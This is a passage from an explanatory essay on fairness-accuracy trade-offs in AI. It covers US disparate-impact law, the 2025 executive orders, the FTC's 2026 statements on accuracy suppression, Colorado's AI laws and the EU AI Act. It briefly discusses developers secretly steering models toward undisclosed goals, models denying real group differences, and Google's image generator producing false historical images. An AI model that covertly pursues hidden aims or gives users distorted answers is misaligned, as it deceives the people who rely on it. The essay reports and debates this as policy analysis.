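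Both governments took something away from everyone, but only Benton County did so to help the excluded group. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that AI developers could do the same by temporarily lowering a model's performance for the majority, so that a company cannot sell it until it works acceptably for everyone. They think levelling down is rarely done for such reasons and mostly happens because it is convenient and nobody notices it.

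### Choices behind a measured trade-off

Some critics object to describing the problem as a trade-off at all. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, point out that researchers often write about the "cost of fairness" but rarely about what is lost by favoring accuracy. This puts the burden of justification on anyone who wants a fairer model. If the hospital already used the program that finds 83 cancers in A and 75 in B, switching to the 90–70 program would find two more cancers in total but miss five more in B.

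Cooper and Abrams also object to treating fairness as strict equality. Affirmative action, for example, treats applicants differently to correct for past disadvantage, which a measure of present equality cannot reflect.

Cooper and Abrams are wary even of collecting more data on badly served groups, which many researchers see as a way to improve both fairness and accuracy. Authorities already watch some of these groups more closely than others, and disclosing gender identity is riskier for transgender people than for most. Cooper and Abrams want researchers to state assumptions like this one and test how their conclusions change without them. For instance, an engineer could ask how much fairness would improve with only a few well-chosen extra facts about each person.

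Fazelpour doesn't reject measured trade-offs, but he argues that they compare models, while a decision-maker has to choose a whole way of making decisions. A hospital should first ask whether the numbers measure what it cares about. It should then ask how doctors will use the model. In one of his examples, two programs and a doctor judge two equally common types of case. These are their average losses, where lower is better:

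| | First type | Second type | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Program 2 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Doctor | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Doctor with program 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.475 |
| Doctor with program 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Program 1 is better by itself, but the doctor does better with program 2, because program 2 is weak on cases the doctor judges well. This works only if someone sends each case to the doctor or the program, whichever judges it better. In the cancer example, a program that finds only 70% of the cancers in group B might be acceptable if radiologists reliably found the rest.

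Effects over time can also change the answer. If a lender approves more people in a disadvantaged group, some of them may default and damage their credit, which would widen the gap the lender wanted to close. An update that makes a model more accurate overall can make it worse in the cases where doctors had learned to trust it. Fazelpour accepts that looking at the whole system also reveals new conflicts. For example, letting more people question a decision can improve it but can also delay a patient's treatment.

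## Whether the law should let fairness override accuracy

Discrimination law limits how hospitals, lenders and employers can balance fairness and accuracy. In the United States, officials disagree about what that law should require of AI. Since 2025 the federal government has argued that some fairness rules make AI systems less truthful, while civil rights groups reply that biased systems are often inaccurate. The European Union asks for both accuracy and control of bias.

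### Disparate impact and its defence

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional, as when a lender refuses people because of their race. Disparate impact is a neutral practice that harms a protected group disproportionately without sufficient justification, even if no one intended the harm. The Supreme Court first accepted the idea in 1971, in a case against the Duke Power Company, which required a high school diploma and certain test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company could not show that they were related to how well people did the work.

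A disparate-impact case normally has three stages:

1. The person suing identifies a practice and shows that it causes the disparity.
2. The organisation can defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate need.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that another practice would meet that need with less disparity.

A lender with an accurate model therefore has a good defence, even if its approval rates are very unequal. The lender with perfect predictions in the earlier example approves 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so B's rate is 40% of A's. Under a rule of thumb from employment cases, anything below 80% is a warning sign. But this lender refuses only people who would default, and no model with a smaller gap would be as accurate.

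Lenders with imperfect models are more vulnerable at the third stage, because an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups may exist. If the alternative is much fairer but one percentage point less accurate, a court has to decide whether it still meets the lender's needs. Under the doctrine, fairness can override accuracy only in cases like this.

### The federal case against disparate impact

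On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. He argued that the doctrine pushes organisations to balance their decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, developed this argument in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* and announced that it would no longer bring such claims in any context.

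The Commission argues that almost every policy affects some groups more than others, so officials can choose whom to accuse. It also thinks the business defence often gives little protection in practice. A cautious company will therefore adjust its decisions until its results for different groups look acceptable. The lender with perfect predictions could raise B's approval rate to 80% of A's by making 200 loans to people in B who will default. Its accuracy would fall to 90%, even though it had a good defence for its original decisions.

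The Commission also distrusts the evidence in these cases. When lenders have no record of applicants' race, investigators often estimate it from surnames and addresses, and critics say this method is often wrong about racial minorities.

The Commission argues that neither of the laws it had used for such claims, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Section 5 of the FTC Act, authorises them. Section 5 bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and does not mention discrimination. The Commission also cites a June 2026 Justice Department opinion that the federal government cannot constitutionally coerce employers into decisions motivated by race. On that reasoning, even choosing the fairer of two equally accurate models might be suspect if a company chose it because of its effect on racial groups.

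The Commission is right that a disparity can come from differences outside the organisation. An accurate model will show one whenever base rates differ. The Commission's claim that the law against intentional discrimination is enough is less convincing for AI. The hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness did not use race, and nobody has shown that its makers meant to harm Black patients, so a disparate-treatment claim would probably have failed. In a disparate-impact case, a court would have considered whether another practice met the hospital's needs, and predicting illness directly would have met them.

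Individuals can still bring such cases despite the Commission's decision, because the doctrine remains part of employment law. The civil liberties group ACLU (2026) cites a man rejected for more than 100 jobs by employers using Workday's screening software. In 2024 a federal court in California let his disparate-impact claims against Workday proceed. State discrimination laws also remain in force.

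### The orders on "woke AI" and "truthful outputs"

President Trump's next order, on 23 July 2025, barred federal agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The order listed ideas the administration objects to, including systemic racism and unconscious bias.

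A third order, on 11 December 2025, went beyond the government's own purchases. It directed the Commission to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require companies to alter a model's "truthful outputs". Its main example was a Colorado law that, in the administration's view, could force models to give false results to avoid affecting groups differently.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado had passed that law in 2024. It required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats or affects protected groups. A disparity with a sufficient justification is normally lawful, so the statute did not simply require equal results.

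xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by forcing developers to discriminate. Three days later the court ordered Colorado's attorney general not to enforce the law until the state had finished writing its rules and the court had ruled on the challenge.

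Colorado replaced the law before that could happen. The replacement, SB 26-189, became law on 14 May and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and gives people rights to notice, an explanation and a review when an automated system helps make an important decision about them. Companies that break it face penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. According to PPC Land, the April court order also covers any law amending the original, so the order might delay enforcement of the new law.

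A lender could meet the new duties without changing its scores. Colorado has moved from fairness to transparency and accountability. The Commission nevertheless thinks the new law raises many of the same concerns, because a developer might still be liable when a customer uses its product in a discriminatory way. This complaint is much weaker, because it depends on what developers might do out of fear of liability, not on what the law tells them to do.

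### The Commission's argument about deception

The FTC responded to the December order on 1 July 2026 by publishing its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The Commission's two members both voted to seek public comments (FTC, 2026), which were due by 31 July. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and there is no public sign that the Commission has finalized it since.

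The argument has five steps:

1. AI companies have led users to expect the most accurate and useful output that the technology allows.
2. A company that deliberately steers a model towards some other goal, without telling users, deceives them and so violates Section 5.
3. Honest errors are not deception. A model that makes something up because of its technical limits does not break the law, although a company may do so by misrepresenting how often this happens.
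4. A company can avoid deception by disclosing its other goals prominently.
5. Federal law overrides any state law that would require a company to deceive its users.

The Commission's example of illegal steering is a company that secretly trains a model to correct what its developers regard as "historical injustices" in the facts.

Some commenters supported parts of this. Sayyed (2026) agrees that AI products have no exemption from Section 5, and cites earlier cases such as the one against DoNotPay, which had claimed its chatbot could replace a lawyer. Sayyed considers the concern about hidden steering valid but criticizes parts of the legal reasoning. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue, because people now rely on them for financial,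 legal and medical help. The libertarian Cato Institute agrees that laws like Colorado's threaten free speech, but it would rather educate users than regulate accuracy.

### What users expect

The Commission's evidence about what people expect of AI is mostly advertising, such as Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking". According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the Commission also says that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them.

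That figure shows that hidden steering could do a lot of damage, but it doesn't show what people expect. Someone may skip the check because they lack time or because the answer doesn't matter much. Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), point out that the Commission cites no survey of users. They add that the Commission's quotations weaken its case, since Anthropic and xAI openly promise different things and customers can choose between them.

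The critics' evidence is not much better. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) cites polls in which Americans say they distrust AI, but a person can distrust a system's answers without suspecting its makers of a hidden aim. The ACLU cites a survey in which 91% of British adults said AI should treat people fairly, which shows what people want rather than what they expect. The ACLU argues more convincingly that customers expect any product to comply with the law, including discrimination law. If so, they would not be surprised that a company had adjusted a hiring tool to comply.

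It also matters whose expectations count. The customer for a credit model is the lender, who may want the best possible prediction of repayment. Applicants, who never chose the model, may care more about equal treatment than about the lender's losses. The ACLU notes that the Commission has long treated people subject to a business practice, including workers, as consumers too.

### Steering and honest mistakes

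To identify steering, the Commission needs some idea of what an unsteered model would do. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that no such model exists. After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text. To make it answer questions, developers must decide which answers are better, and these decisions always reflect somebody's values. The law firm ZwillGen makes a similar objection in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026).

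The earlier example of the nurse's pronoun supports them, because making the model neutral suppressed no truth about the nurse. The objection is weaker when a question has a factual answer, such as whether women are overrepresented in an occupation. A developer who trained a model to deny a correct answer would be steering it away from the truth, whatever the model's starting point.

The exemption for honest errors could have a perverse effect on tools that make decisions. Suppose one lender's network copies the records of loan officers who marked many good risks in group B as bad, while a second lender deliberately corrects for the officers' mistakes. The first lender's errors look honest because nobody intended them. If the Commission judged accuracy by the records, it would investigate the second lender's model, which is better, and leave the first alone.

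The second lender could reply that its model's predictions are closer to the truth, and on the Commission's own theory that should be a complete answer. But this would be hard to prove, because few lenders have unbiased labels to check predictions against.

Google's image generator is probably the best real example for the Commission. Google tuned it deliberately but says the false historical pictures were a mistake, so it is unclear whether the Commission would treat the case as steering or as an honest error.

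### Whether removing bias makes outputs false

Civil rights groups reject the assumption that fairness rules make models less accurate. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organisations call bias "itself a source of inaccurate AI outputs" and say the Commission has not documented one case of a company deceiving a user by complying with civil rights law. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* (2026) warns that systems will learn and repeat inaccurate content unless developers keep working to remove bias. The ACLU cites a LinkedIn algorithm that favoured men because they searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified.

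The evidence on biased records supports this view only where the labels are wrong or measure the wrong thing, as at LinkedIn and in the hospital algorithm. Where the records are correct and base rates differ, requiring equal approval rates makes even a perfect lender less accurate. Blanket instructions to be fair also led language models to deny real differences between groups. The Commission is therefore right to worry about some interventions, but it offers no way to distinguish them from corrections that make a model more truthful.

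One argument in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's comment may even weaken its case. The committee argues that fairness rules can take away little accuracy because automated systems cannot reliably predict human behaviour. But the earlier loan examples showed that requiring equal error rates doesn't reduce accuracy when predictions are perfect and can reduce it a great deal when they are poor.

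The ACLU also argues that these decisions aren't a matter of truth, because refusing someone a job or a flat is conduct, and the law can regulate conduct without making anyone say anything false. This argument fits fairness methods that adjust decision thresholds better than those that change the model's estimates. If a model gives an applicant a 45% chance of repaying, a lender can approve the loan by setting a lower threshold for that applicant's group, without changing the estimate. A fairness penalty during training changes the estimate itself, as it did for the four loan applicants, so a lender who took it as the applicant's real chance of repaying would be misinformed.

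Engineers could keep a model's estimates accurate by training it only for accuracy, then adjust the decisions by using a separate threshold for each group. But doing so openly treats people differently by group, which the law against disparate treatment usually forbids. A company that reduces a disparity this way may therefore be easier to challenge in court than one that uses a less transparent method.

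### Who decides what is accurate

The free-speech objection would apply even if the Commission were right about the technology. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation ask readers to imagine an agency applying the same policy to newspapers. Because newspapers claim to report the truth, the agency would require any paper with an undisclosed ideology to change its editing or print a prominent warning. Courts would almost certainly strike that down. The groups argue that developers make similar editorial choices, and that a later Commission could use the same power against what models say about vaccines or the climate.

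Groups with different politics raise this objection. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, criticises the Commission for assuming that officials can easily separate fact from opinion. The ACLU agrees that the Constitution should protect a developer's choices about what a chatbot may say, but not a hiring tool's rejection of applicants.

The technical findings support the objection most strongly for political slant. Companies that test for even-handedness have no record of the correct neutral answers, and neither would a regulator. The objection is weaker for a tumour detector. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation themselves say that accuracy is easy to understand in medical diagnosis, where a label can be checked, and harder to apply to job applicants. They also accept that the Commission may punish false claims about a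 product.

The Commission would probably reply that it is pursuing only misleading commercial claims, which the Constitution does not protect, as Arnold & Porter suggest. That argument works if a company promises not to train its model ideologically and then does so. It works less well if the company promised only that the model would be "helpful", because officials would then have to decide what a helpful answer is.

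### Disclosure and state law

In the Commission's view, a company can have its model pursue goals besides accuracy if it tells people. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reprints a passage in which the Commission asks companies to make clear when they prioritise objectives that users would not expect. A sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough, and the warning must become more prominent as the model departs further from users' expectations.

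Arnold & Porter point out that it is unclear whether a simple statement that the system's outputs comply with discrimination law would be enough. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that the Commission is asking companies to confess to putting ideology above accuracy, which many companies would deny doing. They would prefer factual disclosures, such as the sources of the training data, results on established tests, or the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation. The July 2025 order already lets companies that sell to the government meet its transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt.

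A system prompt shows only part of what shapes a model. Anthropic also trains its models for even-handedness, and nobody could see the effect of that training in the prompt. For a credit model, a more useful disclosure would give each group's error rates and the accuracy of the most accurate model the lender considered. Customers could then see roughly how much accuracy the lender gave up and for whom, without the lender having to describe its ideology.

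The option of disclosure also weakens the Commission's case against the states. Even when Congress has not said so, federal law can override a state law if a company cannot obey both or if the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose. But if a company can cure deception by disclosure, it can adjust its model to satisfy Colorado, tell its users and obey both laws. The laws would conflict only if a state required the adjustment and also forbade the company to mention it, whereas Colorado's new law requires companies to tell people more.

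Arnold & Porter think the Commission could still argue that state laws are an obstacle because they push companies into changes that are hard to explain to users. However, courts look for an actual conflict with a particular state law, and the ACLU notes that the Supreme Court has refused to rely on an agency's bare assertion of a conflict. A policy statement also does not have the force of law. Companies can learn from it which cases the Commission may bring, but a judge would have to decide whether the Commission's theory is right.

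Even an untested threat can change what companies do. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law fears that companies will cut back their work on discrimination because obeying a state law could now lead to a federal investigation. The Commission itself makes the opposite complaint about disparate impact, that fear of lawsuits makes companies do more than the law requires.

The Commission also read Section 5 very differently in its two statements. When it gave up discrimination claims in August, it argued that Congress does not grant sweeping powers in vague words. Critics of the July proposal can make the same argument against a general power to police the accuracy of AI. The comparison is inexact because Section 5 names deception, but the Commission has to read that word very broadly to cover a developer's unstated values.

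### Accuracy and bias control in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does not make regulators choose between the goals in advance. It places its main duties on high-risk systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Among other things, the provider of such a system has to:

- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions
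- check the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them
- make the system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output
- design it so that people can oversee it

Providers may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias. This removes an obstacle that many American lenders face, because a company cannot measure a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to each one.

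The Act names no measure of fairness and does not define an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A lender with calibrated scores and a lender with equal error rates could therefore both claim to have dealt with bias, even though the two standards usually conflict. But the Act does require providers to record in their technical documentation any trade-offs they made to meet its requirements, so a regulator can ask a lender why it did or did not give up accuracy for fairness.

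Under European equality law, a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving a legitimate aim. As in American disparate-impact cases, an organisation can cite accuracy to defend a disparity, but the defence fails if a less harmful model would have achieved the same aim.

European regulators have not yet had to apply the high-risk duties. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Colorado's rights to notice, explanation and review are due to begin almost a year before the December 2027 date, if the court allows the state to enforce them.
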